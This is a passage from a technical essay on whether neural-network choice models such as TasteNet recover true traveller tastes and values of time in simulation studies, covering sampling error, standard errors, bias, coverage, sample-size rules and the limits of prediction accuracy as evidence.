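Three logit models served as comparisons. MNL-TRUE, the benchmark, contains every term of the true formula, and the team estimated its 15 coefficients from the same 10,000 choices. The other two, MNL-I and MNL-II, leave out some of the interactions.

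Designing a network requires several decisions that a logit model does not. Han and colleagues found that one hidden layer was enough to match the accuracy of the true model. They varied its width from 10 to 100 units and tried four strengths of a penalty on large weights, two nonlinear functions for the hidden units and the two sign constraints. They trained every combination 100 times from different random starting weights. If the widths rose in steps of ten, as in their later search on survey data, that makes 160 combinations and 16,000 fitted networks. Wang, Sun and colleagues tried six combinations from five random starts when they rebuilt TasteNet as a baseline for a newer method in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026).

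The team chose the combination of 60 hidden units and a moderate penalty because it had the lowest average NLL on the development set. This network has 363 adjustable parameters, compared with the benchmark's 15. The true utility function played no part in the choice. Choosing the network whose estimated tastes were closest to the true ones would have made the method look better than it is, because an analyst with survey data cannot select a model that way.

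### Reading coefficients out of the network

The network only turns one person's traits into that person's two coefficients, and none of its 363 numbers corresponds to the −0.2 on $inc \cdot full$. To compare the network with the true formula, Han and colleagues compute its time coefficient for every simulated person and regress these values on the formula's seven terms: an intercept, the three traits and their three pairwise products. They do the same for the waiting coefficient. The constant $ASC_1$ needs no regression because it is in the logit part of the model.

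A fitted network's outputs contain no random noise, unlike the data in an ordinary regression, so the regression would fit perfectly if the outputs followed the seven terms exactly. Any residual is a difference between the learned function and the best formula of that form.

This works only because the experimenter knows which terms to use. Imagine a network that had learned the true time coefficient perfectly, and an analyst who regressed its output on income, full-time work and flexibility alone. In this population a flexible schedule is unrelated to the other two traits, so the regression would return its average effect. With a mean income of about 0.386 dollars a minute, and half of the people in full-time work, that effect is

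$$0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.386 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.119$$

The true coefficient on $flex$ is 0.05. The analyst would conclude that a flawless network was off by 139 percent.

A regression with the wrong terms can also hide the network's errors. Suppose the network's value of time levels off above 40 dollars an hour while the true one keeps rising. A regression that is linear in income averages over the bend and may return a slope close to the true one, so the error would not show in the coefficients. Even a regression with the correct terms can miss errors. The true formula has no three-way term $inc \cdot full \cdot flex$, so if the network had wrongly learned one, the regression would spread its effect over the other coefficients or leave it in the residuals. Han and colleagues therefore also compare each person's estimated value of time with the true one, which doesn't require a list of terms.

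### What the network recovered

These are the results on the data with independent travel and waiting times. The coefficient error is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the gap between estimate and truth as a percentage of the truth, averaged over the 15 coefficients.

| | Network, best run | Network, average over 100 runs | Correctly specified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy, test choices | 78.9% | 78.5% | 78.4% |
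| Coefficient error (MAPE) | 13.2% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Error in value of time | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Error in value of time, dollars per hour | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error in value of waiting time | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The network predicts as well as both the correctly specified model and the true utility function, which predicts 78.8 percent of choices correctly. The best run and the benchmark differ by half a percentage point, or ten choices out of 2,000, which is well within chance variation. Their likelihoods are equally close.

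The network's values of time are also accurate. Their error of 15 cents an hour is more than three times the benchmark's, but far smaller than the margins planners already allow for.

Both models do worse on waiting time, probably because a typical choice carries less information about the value of a minute's wait. The data were designed with waiting times that span 25 minutes and travel times that span 95. The benchmark's standard errors, which measure how much its estimates would vary from one sample of choices to another, fit this explanation. They are mostly about four times as large for the waiting time coefficients as for the corresponding travel time coefficients, close to the ratio of the two ranges.

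### Why the coefficients look worse than the function

The coefficient error is 13.2 percent, much larger than the value-of-time error of 0.8 percent. Almost a third of the coefficient error comes from one coefficient, the one on $inc \cdot flex$ for travel time. Its true value is 0.05, but the regression on the best run's output gives 0.0819, which is 64 percent too high.

For the full-time, flexible worker earning 30 dollars an hour, this error lowers the estimated value of time by 1.6 cents a minute. But the regression also gives 0.0823 instead of 0.1 for $full \cdot flex$, which raises the estimate by 1.8 cents. With the smaller errors in the other five terms included, the worker's estimated time coefficient is −0.3749, and the true value is −0.375. The estimated value of time is 22.49 dollars an hour instead of 22.50.

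Such cancellation is expected. Among full-time workers with flexible schedules, the recovered line is 0.064 + 0.622 $inc$ and the true line is 0.05 + 0.65 $inc$. The recovered line starts too high and rises too slowly, and the two cross at an income of 29.70 dollars an hour, almost exactly the group's median. At 48 dollars an hour, the estimate is 33.68 dollars against a true 34.20. At an income of zero it would be 28 percent too high, but nobody in this group earns close to zero. The choices determine the line's height at the incomes people actually have, but they constrain much less how that height divides between an intercept and a slope, or between one interaction and another.

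The errors do not cancel equally well for everyone. For a flexible worker without a full-time job who earns 15 dollars an hour, the recovered formula gives 9.42 dollars an hour instead of 9.75, an error of about 3 percent.

Percentages also exaggerate errors in small coefficients. The error of 0.032 on the $inc \cdot flex$ coefficient of 0.05 is 64 percent, but the same error on the income coefficient of −0.5 would be 6 percent. The average gives every coefficient equal weight, even one that contributes little to anyone's utility.

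The coefficient error even depends on how one writes the formula. The best run's average error is 14.4 percent over the seven terms for travel time, but 5.5 percent when the same recovered formula is written as four lines, each with its own intercept and slope. The network and its values of time are the same in both cases. An analyst who needs only the value of time can largely ignore this problem, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to report a finding such as "flexible schedules weaken the effect of income", because that claim depends on the single coefficient that the network recovered worst.

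Not all of the error comes from the network. The constant $ASC_1$ is −0.1315 in the best run and −0.1325 in the benchmark, both almost a third larger in magnitude than the true value of −0.10. The two models are very different, so such similar errors suggest chance variation in the 10,000 choices they share.

### One hundred starting points

The 100 runs show how much the network's estimates depend on its starting weights, a problem that a logit model with linear utility does not have. Accuracy hardly varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The coefficient on $inc \cdot flex$ for travel time varies much more, with an average of 0.063 and a standard deviation of 0.032. An analyst could not use accuracy to tell a run with a coefficient of 0.031 from one with a coefficient of 0.095, though each is only one standard deviation from the average.

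For the travel-time coefficients, the spread between runs is about two to three and a half times the benchmark's standard error. For most waiting coefficients, the two are about equal. Training a network once and reporting only the usual statistical uncertainty would therefore leave out variation between runs that is at least as large.

Averaging the 100 sets of coefficients before comparing them with the truth reduces the error from 23.6 to 17.7 percent. Averaging does not remove the rest because the runs share it. For example, the value of time rises more steeply with income among full-time workers, and the average run understates this difference in slope by 28 percent, while the benchmark understates it by 5 percent. The penalty on large weights may be partly responsible, since it favours flatter functions, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

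The best run seems to be the one with the lowest NLL on the development set, which is how Han and colleagues define it for their survey data. An analyst who doesn't know the true tastes could select a run the same way. In this test, the best run produced more accurate coefficients and values of time than the average run, except that on the correlated data its value-of-time error was larger than average, at 30 cents an hour against 23. Choosing the best-predicting run is a sensible default, but it doesn't reliably find the most accurate taste estimates.

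All 100 runs used the same choices, so their spread doesn't show how much the results would vary from sample to sample. Measuring that requires simulating the choices again. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2024), in *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models*, did so 1,000 times for a network of the same general design, drawing new random terms for every traveller each time. On their smaller data set, the network's estimates of the average coefficients were off by 0.17 to 0.18 on average, and those of a correctly specified logit by at most 0.01. Some of a network's error can therefore remain even after averaging over many samples.

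### People the sample hardly contains

The value-of-time errors in the table are averages over people drawn from the same population as the training data, so they mostly reflect common kinds of people. Han and colleagues also created 200 new people, 50 in each of the four groups, with incomes from 0 to 60 dollars an hour in steps of 1.20, and plotted each model's values of time against income.

The network's curves follow the true lines over most of the range, though they are not quite straight. Near both ends of the income scale, they are less accurate and differ more between runs. Han and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. Only 208 of the 10,000 people in the training data earn less than 10 or more than 50 dollars an hour.

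That count understates the problem, because income and full-time work go together in the simulated population. An income of 45 dollars an hour is well inside the range from 10 to 50, so checking each trait separately would not flag it, but practically everyone who earns that much works full time. Given the team's distributions, one would expect only one or two of the roughly 5,000 people without full-time jobs to earn more than 30 dollars an hour. In the evenly spread test, about half of the people without full-time jobs do. By the same calculation, more than half of the 200 test people have incomes outside the range that covers the middle 98 percent of their own group in the simulated population. For them, the network either extends a line it learned from poorer or richer people or relies on the other group, whose true line has a different slope.

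The correctly specified model does better because its coefficients apply at every income, so people in the middle of the range help to determine the line at the ends. This advantage depends on having the right formula. Han and colleagues note that MNL-II, which omits some terms, can be further off than the network for unusual people.

*A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler form of the experiment, an idea that goes back to Han's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Neural-embedded discrete choice models*. The network had to learn only the time coefficient and needed just seven hidden units. For people like those in the training data, its average error in the value of time was 0.3 percent, against 0.5 percent for the correctly specified model, which had the true formula. For 200 people with evenly spread traits, the errors were 1.6 and 1.5 percent, so both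 models lost accuracy on unusual people and were about equally accurate.

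## Sampling error and the right benchmark

The correctly specified model in Han and colleagues' experiment had every term of the true formula and still missed the planted coefficients by 8.1 percent on average. It missed because 10,000 random choices contain limited information about the utility function behind them. Another 10,000 choices from the same simulated people would have led to different estimates. Even a perfect network fitted to the original choices would have some error for the same reason.

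### The standard error of one coefficient

Suppose two options differ in one attribute, the difference $x$ is either +1 or −1, and the experimenter sets the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.5. The better option is then chosen with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 0.622. In 1,000 simulated choices, it is chosen about 622 times on average, with a standard deviation of 15 between simulations. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\beta$ is the log-odds of the observed share. If the better option is chosen 638 times, the estimate is ln(638/362), or 0.57. If it is chosen 607 times, the estimate is 0.43.

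The general formula comes from the shape of the log-likelihood. Let $y$ be 1 if the person chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the probability of the first option. One choice adds $y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)$ to the log-likelihood. Since $P$ changes with $\beta$ at the rate $xP(1-P)$, the first and second derivatives of this term are

$$x(y - P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -x^2 P(1-P)$$

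The second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. Its sum over the sample, with the sign reversed, is the information:

$$I = \sum_n x_n^2 P_n (1 - P_n)$$

At the true $\beta$ the first derivative is zero on average. In any one sample, however, its sum $g$ is a random number with variance $I$, because $y$ has variance $P(1-P)$. A parabola with slope $g$ and curvature $I$ peaks at a distance $g/I$, so the estimate misses the truth by about $g/I$. The standard deviation of that miss is $\sqrt{I}/I$, which gives the standard error:

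$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I}}$$

In the example, each choice contributes 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235 to the information. With 1,000 choices, the information is 235 and the standard error is 0.065. With 10,000 choices, they are 2,350 and 0.021. About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, or between 0.37 and 0.63 for the smaller sample and between 0.46 and 0.54 for the larger. The average error is about 10 percent of the coefficient with 1,000 choices and 3 percent with 10,000. A network that missed by 10 percent with 1,000 choices would be doing as well as a model fitted with the true formula.

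The information also depends on the options. If the attribute difference is 5 instead of 1, the better option wins 92 percent of the time, each choice adds 1.75 to the information, and the standard error with 1,000 choices falls to 0.024. But very large differences make estimation worse. At a difference of 20, about 96 percent of samples contain no one who picks the worse option, and the estimate is infinite, as in the car-ownership example.

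When a model has several coefficients, the information is a matrix, which Hetzenecker and Osterhaus write out for the logit model. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of this matrix's inverse.

### Beating the truth on the training data

Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that fit the sample best, and those are almost never the true ones. A fitted model with the correct formula therefore has a lower training NLL than the utility function that generated the choices. In Han and colleagues' first data set, the fitted benchmark has a training NLL of 0.46424, compared with 0.46460 for the true function.

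The same parabola gives the expected size of this gap. Moving one coefficient from its true value to the peak raises the log-likelihood by half the squared miss, measured in standard errors, and that averages one half. For $k$ coefficients and $N$ choices, the expected gap in average NLL is

$$\frac{k}{2N} = \frac{15}{2 \times 10{,}000} = 0.00075$$

The actual gap is 0.00036 in the first data set and 0.00106 in the second, where travel and waiting times are correlated. Both are within the range expected by chance.

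On new choices, the fitted model should lose about as much as it gained on the training choices. In the four comparisons that the development and test sets allow, the benchmark's NLL minus the true function's is 0.00014, −0.00092, 0.00173 and 0.00118, an average of 0.00053. Differences this small show up only when both models are evaluated on the same choices, because the true function's NLL varies much more from one set of choices to another. In the first data set, it ranges from 0.441 on the development choices to 0.465 on the training choices, a difference about thirty times the expected gap between the models.

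The network's training NLL is 0.46523, higher than the true function's 0.46460. Its 60 hidden units could have reproduced the true straight lines over the incomes in the data, so minimising NLL alone would have brought it to 0.46460 or lower if the search had found the minimum. Either the penalty on large weights or an incomplete search kept the NLL above that value, so the network's extra error is not simply overfitting.

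On the 2,000 test choices the order reverses, and the network's best run has a lower NLL (0.44293) than the true function (0.44655). No model can beat the true probabilities on average, so a lead on one test set is usually due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce a lead this large. The difference in log-likelihood adds up to 7.2 over the 2,000 choices, so the network assigned the observed choices about 1,400 times the likelihood that the true function did. For a model fitted to other data, this ratio averages exactly one over all possible test sets, so a ratio of 1,400 can occur in at most one test set in 1,400. Han and colleagues do not comment on the gap, but they may have computed the two scores in slightly different ways. In the second data set the true function has the lowest test NLL, at 0.45110, followed by the benchmark at 0.45228 and the network at 0.45345.

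### Measuring the network's error in standard errors

The planted values show how far off an estimate is, while the benchmark shows how much of that error the data made hard to avoid. According to the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, an unbiased estimate cannot have a smaller variance than the information allows. In large samples the correctly specified model comes close to this limit. Dividing the network's error by the benchmark's standard error therefore separates errors that sampling could explain from errors that it could not. These are four coefficients from the best run on the first data set:

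| Coefficient | Truth | Network | Error in percent | Benchmark's standard error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $full \cdot flex$, travel time | 0.10 | 0.0823 | 18 | 0.0044 | 4.0 |
| $inc \cdot flex$, travel time | 0.05 | 0.0819 | 64 | 0.0135 | 2.4 |
| $inc \cdot full$, waiting time | −0.30 | −0.2123 | 29 | 0.0761 | 1.2 |
| Constant | −0.10 | −0.1315 | 32 | 0.0257 | 1.2 |

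The 18 percent error is the clearest failure of the network, because these choices determine that coefficient very precisely. The 29 percent error in the waiting-time coefficient is not evidence against the network. The other 11 coefficients are within 1.2 standard errors of their true values.

Comparing the network only with the benchmark would also be a mistake, because with a few hundred choices both models might be badly wrong. Knowing that the network does as well as the true formula would then be of little use to a planner.

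### When travel and waiting times are correlated

In Han and colleagues' second data set, travel time and waiting time have a correlation of 0.6, which makes it harder to tell from the choices which of the two delays people are avoiding. In a linear regression, this correlation would multiply the standard errors by $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 1.25$, a 25 percent increase. The benchmark's standard errors for the 14 taste coefficients rise by a similar amount, 19 to 24 percent.

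| | Network, best run | Network, average over 100 runs | Correctly specified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient error (RMSE) | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Coefficient error (MAPE) | 15.7% | 24.3% | 11.2% |
| Error in value of time, dollars per hour | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Error in value of waiting time, dollars per hour | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors dominate it. The best network run has half the RMSE of the model with the true formula, but its average percentage error is higher, and its values of time are more than three times as far off.

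Most of the contradiction comes from two coefficients, the income terms for waiting time, which account for 87 percent of the benchmark's total squared error. The benchmark has −0.914 instead of −0.8 for $inc$ and −0.174 instead of −0.3 for $inc \cdot full$. These errors nearly cancel for full-time workers with fixed schedules, for whom the two coefficients add up to −1.088, against a true slope of −1.1. The value of time depends on the seven travel-time terms and not on these two coefficients. On the travel-time terms, the benchmark's RMSE is 0.003 and the network's is 0.016. For a flexible worker without a full-time job who earns 15 dollars an hour, the true value of time is 9.75 dollars an hour. The network's recovered formula gives 9.08 and the benchmark's gives 9.65.

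The benchmark's RMSE almost doubles between the two data sets, from 0.024 to 0.047. Han and colleagues attribute this to the correlation and suggest that a linear model is more sensitive to it than a network. But the benchmark's standard errors imply a typical RMSE of about 0.034 in the first data set and 0.041 in the second, an increase of only about a fifth. By chance, the RMSE was below its typical value in the first sample and above it in the second, which fits the small and large training gaps above. With one sample of each kind, the experiment cannot establish that networks handle correlated attributes better than linear models do.

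### New choices, new starting weights, new splits

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the law of total variance to separate the effect of new data on a network's estimates from the effect of new starting weights. For an estimate $\hat\beta$, a training sample $S$ and the randomness of training $O$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathrm{E}_O[\hat\beta \mid S]\big) + \mathrm{E}_S\big(\mathrm{Var}_O[\hat\beta \mid S]\big)$$

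The first term is sampling error. The experimenter estimates it by averaging over many starts for each sample and measuring how much the average varies between samples. Retraining on a single sample helps estimate only the second term.

Han and colleagues recommend estimating the model about 100 times from different starting weights to measure the uncertainty in the estimates. But every run uses the same choices, so the spread between runs doesn't include sampling error. For example, the true value of the constant $ASC_1$ is −0.10. In the first data set, the 100 runs average −0.132 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so the average is precise to about 0.002. An analyst who treated the runs as 100 independent measurements would rule out −0.10. The benchmark estimate is off by the same amount, but its standard error of 0.026 means it is consistent with −0.10. In the second data set, which has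 new choices, the runs average −0.063 and the benchmark gives −0.054, so both errors are in the opposite direction.

*Position* (2025) finds the same problem in networks outside choice modelling. Ensembles of networks that differ only in their starting weights mostly capture the randomness of training, and in one of the paper's experiments they understated the total variance in about 80 percent of cases. A larger sample shrinks the first term of the formula but need not remove the second. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that variation from the training procedure remains even with infinite data.

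Splitting the data again is only a partial substitute for new data. Two random training sets of 10,000, drawn from the same 14,000 choices, share about 7,100 of them, so their estimates vary only about half as much as estimates from fresh simulations would. New splits also change the test set. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that test scores varied more when the split changed than when the model's random seed did, but a change in test score doesn't imply a change in the estimated coefficients.

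With survey data, an analyst can only resample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, trains an ensemble on each of many resampled copies of the training data. In a recovery test, the analyst can simulate new choices instead. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus did this, as did Sifringer and colleagues. Using 100 simulated data sets with ten starts each would mean fitting 1,000 networks, far fewer than Han and colleagues appear to have fitted while searching for the best settings.

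### Bias, variance and coverage

Repeated simulations also make it possible to split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the average estimate minus the truth, and variance measures the scatter of the estimates around their average. The squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the variance. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reports the bias, standard deviation and RMSE for a choice model with four parameters, each with a true value of 0.5. For one of them, at a sample size of 50, the bias is 0.062, the standard deviation 0.196 and the RMSE 0.206. At a sample size of 200, the figures are 0.012, 0.079 and 0.080, so nearly all the remaining error is scatter.

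Low scatter alone does not make estimates accurate. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, points out that halving every estimate also halves its standard error. A penalty on a network's weights can similarly make its estimates more stable while pulling them away from the truth. The Cramér-Rao limit for unbiased estimates does not apply to such a network, so the network's RMSE can sometimes be smaller than the benchmark.

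An analyst with real data has one estimate and an interval around it. Coverage is the share of simulated data sets in which that interval contains the true value, and for a 95 percent interval it should be 95 percent. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus computed it over 1,000 simulations for the average time coefficient in a population of travellers:

| Method | Coverage, about 6,800 choices | Average standard error | Coverage, 50,000 choices | Average standard error |
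|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly specified logit | 96% | 0.07 | 94% | 0.03 |
| Logit with the same tastes for everyone | 0% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.02 |
| Network, ordinary standard errors | 100% | 3.13 | 100% | 1.27 |
| Network, corrected | 95% | 1.59 | 95% | 0.45 |
| Network, corrected, with a strong penalty | 59% | 0.43 | 86% | 0.14 |

The confidence intervals from the logit with uniform tastes never contain the true value, because they are narrow and centred on the wrong value. More data makes this worse by narrowing them further. The network's intervals, computed with ordinary standard errors, are too wide. They always contain the true value, but in the smaller sample they exclude zero only 2 percent of the time, so an analyst could rarely conclude that travellers dislike travel time.

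The correction, from *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, adjusts the average coefficient for errors in the learned taste functions, using choices that played no part in learning them. It needs a second network to estimate how informative different travellers' choices are, and the penalty in the last row applies to that network. Without the penalty, the coverage is right, but in the smaller sample the standard error is more than twenty times the benchmark's. The penalty shrinks the standard error but adds bias, so the intervals miss the true value too often. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus instead recommend splitting the sample several times and taking the median result, as they did for the figures in the table.

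### How many simulations

Coverage and bias are estimated from a limited number of simulations, which introduces Monte Carlo error. The standard error of estimated coverage is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/R}$, where $c$ is the coverage and $R$ is the number of simulated data sets. With 100 data sets and a true coverage of 95 percent, this is 2.2 percentage points, so observed coverages of 92 and 98 percent would both be compatible with valid intervals. With the 1,000 data sets that Hetzenecker and Osterhaus used, it is 0.7 points, and reducing it to half a point takes 1,900 data sets. For bias, the Monte Carlo error is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by $\sqrt{R}$. In the one-coefficient example with 1,000 choices, it would be about 0.0065 with 100 simulations.

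Researchers often don't report Monte Carlo error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed 100 simulation studies in one volume of a medical statistics journal, and 93 did not mention it. The error matters less when comparing methods on the same simulated choices, because an unlucky draw then tends to affect all of them.

### How many choices

The best-known sample-size rule for neural networks in choice modelling comes from Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2018), who recommended at least 50 observations per weight in *Is your dataset big enough?*, when the common rule was ten. They simulated choices among three options with two attributes, under nine true models, and trained small networks of 43 to 83 weights on increasing amounts of the data. They called a sample sufficient once predictive performance had almost stopped improving with more data. That took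 22 to 54 observations per weight on the simulated data and 27 to 31 on three real data sets, and they rounded to 50 to be safe.

The rule concerns prediction only. Alwosheel and colleagues did not compare learned coefficients or taste functions with the true ones, and they wrote that analysts at the time used trained networks mostly for forecasting. They also found that networks needed more data when choices were less noisy, because there was more to learn. Less noise often makes a coefficient easier to estimate, as the information formula shows, so reducing noise can increase the data needed for prediction while reducing the data needed to estimate a coefficient.

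Researchers still apply the rule. Nowak cites it to argue that a network with 2,353 weights would need almost 118,000 comparisons, so a real study with several thousand per group of respondents could not support one. Nowak proposes also fitting a simpler statistical model and deciding how to compare the two models before seeing the results.

Recovery tests do not show a threshold at 50 choices per parameter. The rule would require 18,150 choices for TasteNet's 363 parameters, but Han and colleagues used 10,000 and recovered the values of time to within about 1 percent. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus used 50,000 choices for a network with about 1,200 weights, or about 40 per weight. Its average coefficients were nearly unbiased, but its ordinary intervals were still far too wide. *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (2025) uses far fewer observations per parameter.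 It estimates two coefficients alongside a heavily parameterised network, and in its classification experiments, with only 500 to 2,000 observations, the 95 percent intervals covered the truth 93 to 97 percent of the time.

Small samples can still be a problem. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), intervals from a model that combines a behavioural formula with a network had the right coverage, while those from an unstructured network had too little coverage when data were scarce. *A Neural Network Based Choice Model for Assortment Optimization* (2023) found that 1,000 choices were too few for any method when the true model was complex. It found 100,000 enough for its networks, though it too judged them by predictive loss. The number of weights seems to matter less than the structure around the network and the quantity the analyst wants to estimate.

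When the goal is recovery, the information formula is a better starting point for choosing a sample size. In the one-coefficient example, a standard error of 5 percent of the true value requires about 6,800 choices, and one of 1 percent requires about 170,000. For a larger model, the experimenter can simulate the planned survey, fit the correct formula and check the standard errors. In Han and colleagues' first data set, 10,000 choices are enough to estimate the effect of income on the travel-time coefficient to within 4 percent. But reaching 5 percent for the $inc \cdot full$ term in waiting time would take roughly 250,000 choices, even for an analyst who knew the true formula.

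## Why accurate prediction does not establish recovery

The network in Han and colleagues' experiment predicted choices as well as the true utility function did, and its values of time were accurate too. With survey data, an analyst can check only the predictions. Some researchers argue that good predictions nearly guarantee good values of time. How far that is true depends on how the analyst scores the predictions and on which feature of utility the analyst wants to recover.

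### The same prediction from different utilities

Suppose a group of commuters takes the train with probability 0.70, and a model puts that probability at 0.55. The model and the true utility function both predict the train for everyone, and both are right 70 percent of the time. Their accuracy is identical, but the log-odds give very different utility differences:

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

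At 0.045 units of utility per minute, the commuters' true preference for the train is worth 19 minutes of travel time, but the model's estimate is 4.5 minutes. A third model that assigned the train a probability of 0.99 would have the same accuracy, but its estimate would be 102 minutes.

The NLL distinguishes the three. A model that gives the train a probability of $q$ has an expected NLL of

$$-0.70 \ln q - 0.30 \ln(1 - q)$$

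which is 0.611 at the true value of 0.70, 0.658 at 0.55 and 1.389 at 0.99. Its slope is zero only where $0.70/q = 0.30/(1-q)$, at $q = 0.70$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if the true distribution has the best expected score and no other forecast matches it. Accuracy meets only the weaker half of this definition. No forecast beats the true probability, but every $q$ above 0.5 ties with it.

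Some scores are better for a wrong forecast than for the true probability. For example, the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome is smallest for a forecast of 1 whenever the true probability is above one half. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of statistics notes, includes the proof as an exercise. Among these commuters, a forecast of 1 has an average gap of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the true probability.

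### What likelihood misses

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true choice probabilities get the best average score over unlimited choices, but in a real sample a wrong model can easily score as well as the right one.

The expected amount by which a model's NLL exceeds that of the truth is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model's utility difference is off by $\delta$, and $\delta$ is small, the divergence per choice is approximately

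$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(1-P)\, \delta^2$$

Over $N$ new choices, the model's log-likelihood falls short by $NK$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2NK}$. A reasonable threshold for detecting the shortfall is when its average is twice its standard deviation, which happens at $N = 8/K$. For the model with a probability of 0.55, $K$ is 0.047, so detection takes about 170 choices. For a model whose utility differences are all off by 0.2, with $P(1-P)$ around 0.2, $K$ is 0.004 and detection takes 2,000 choices, the size of Han and colleagues' test set. An error of 0.2 is worth more than four minutes of travel time to the commuter in the worked example.

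A narrow range of attribute values makes errors much harder to detect. Suppose the fares are equal and the true utility difference between train and car is $-0.045\,\Delta T$, where $\Delta T$ is the number of extra minutes the train takes. In the data, $\Delta T$ is spread evenly between 20 and 40. One analyst fits the correct straight line, and another fits the curve $3.22 - 1.35 \ln \Delta T$. Both use the correct cost coefficient of −0.004 for each cent of fare.

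| Extra minutes by train | Probability of train, line | Probability of train, curve | Value of time per hour, line | Value of time per hour, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.74 | $6.75 | $40.50 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.30 | $6.75 | $10.13 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | $6.75 | $6.75 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.15 | $6.75 | $5.06 |

Between 20 and 40 minutes, the two probabilities never differ by more than 1.6 percentage points, and detecting the difference would take about 140,000 choices. Yet the curve's value of time is 50 percent too high at one end of that range and 25 percent too low at the other. It is six times too high at five minutes, a travel time for which a planner might want a forecast when considering a faster line.

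Correlated attributes have a similar effect. Suppose two attributes each have a mean of zero, a variance of one and a true coefficient of −0.5, and a model estimates the coefficients as −0.6 and −0.4. Their ratio is 1.5 instead of 1. If the attributes have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in utility has a variance of $0.02(1-\rho)$, because the two mistakes partly cancel when the attributes move together. With $P(1-P)$ again around 0.2, detecting the error takes about 4,000 choices when the attributes are uncorrelated and about 80,000 when their correlation is 0.95.

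### Better predictions with worse coefficients

In MNL-I, the simpler of Han and colleagues' two incomplete logit models, the coefficients for travel and waiting time depend on income, full-time work and a flexible schedule, without interactions. MNL-II adds one interaction to each coefficient.

The paper is inconsistent about which interaction MNL-II adds. The equation has income times full-time work, but the table of estimates and its discussion have income times flexible schedule. The estimates show that the table is right. For a full-time worker with a fixed schedule who earns 30 dollars an hour, the true value of time is 33 dollars an hour. MNL-II gives 32.43 dollars if the added coefficient belongs to income times flexible schedule, but 23.39 dollars if it belongs to income times full-time work. The second reading would mean errors of almost ten dollars for a quarter of the population,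 which is incompatible with the average error of 80 cents that Han and colleagues report.

| | MNL-I | MNL-II | Correctly specified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, test choices | 0.579 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| Prediction accuracy, test choices | 73.9% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Coefficient error (MAPE) | 31% | 132% | 8% |
| Error in value of time | 11.0% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Error in value of waiting time | 17.7% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

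MNL-II predicts choices better than MNL-I, but its coefficients are four times as far from the true ones. Its values of time, however, are more than twice as accurate. The same pattern appears in the data set with correlated travel and waiting times. Han and colleagues warn that an analyst might never notice the bias in MNL-II's coefficients, because the model's predictions look like an improvement.

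MNL-II's coefficients are wrong because income substitutes for full-time work. In the true formula, a flexible schedule lowers the value of time by 0.05 + 0.05 $inc$ + 0.1 $full$ dollars a minute. MNL-II has no term for the combination of full-time work and a flexible schedule, but full-time workers in the simulation earn about twice as much as the others, so the income term can account for much of the missing effect. The fitted reduction is 0.005 + 0.301 $inc$. At each group's median income, this is 15.6 cents a minute for full-time workers and 8.0 cents for the others, compared with true reductions of 17.5 and 6.3 cents. Both estimates are within two cents of the true values, even though the model's coefficient on $inc \cdot flex$ is six times the true one.

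The figure of 132 percent also exaggerates the difference between the two models. Almost three quarters of that figure comes from the two added interactions, whose true values are small. On the nine coefficients that both models estimate, the average errors are 52 percent for MNL-I and 62 percent for MNL-II. Han and colleagues also divide by all 15 true coefficients but count the omitted ones as having no error, which helps MNL-I because it omits six. Omitting a term sets its coefficient to zero, which is an error of 100 percent. With those errors included, the averages are 71 percent for MNL-I and 158 percent for MNL-II.

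Even for the value of time, MNL-II is better only for people who are common in the data. For someone without a full-time job who has a fixed schedule and earns 45 dollars an hour, the true value of time is 28.50 dollars an hour, while MNL-I gives 34.87 and MNL-II gives 38.10. If people in this group earned one dollar an hour more, their true value of time would rise by 50 cents, but MNL-I gives 66 cents and MNL-II gives 80. A planner who needs an average value of time for today's population should therefore prefer MNL-II, but one who wants to know how rising wages will change the value of time for people without full-time jobs would do better with MNL-I, even though it predicts choices less accurately.

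### The case for judging models by their probabilities

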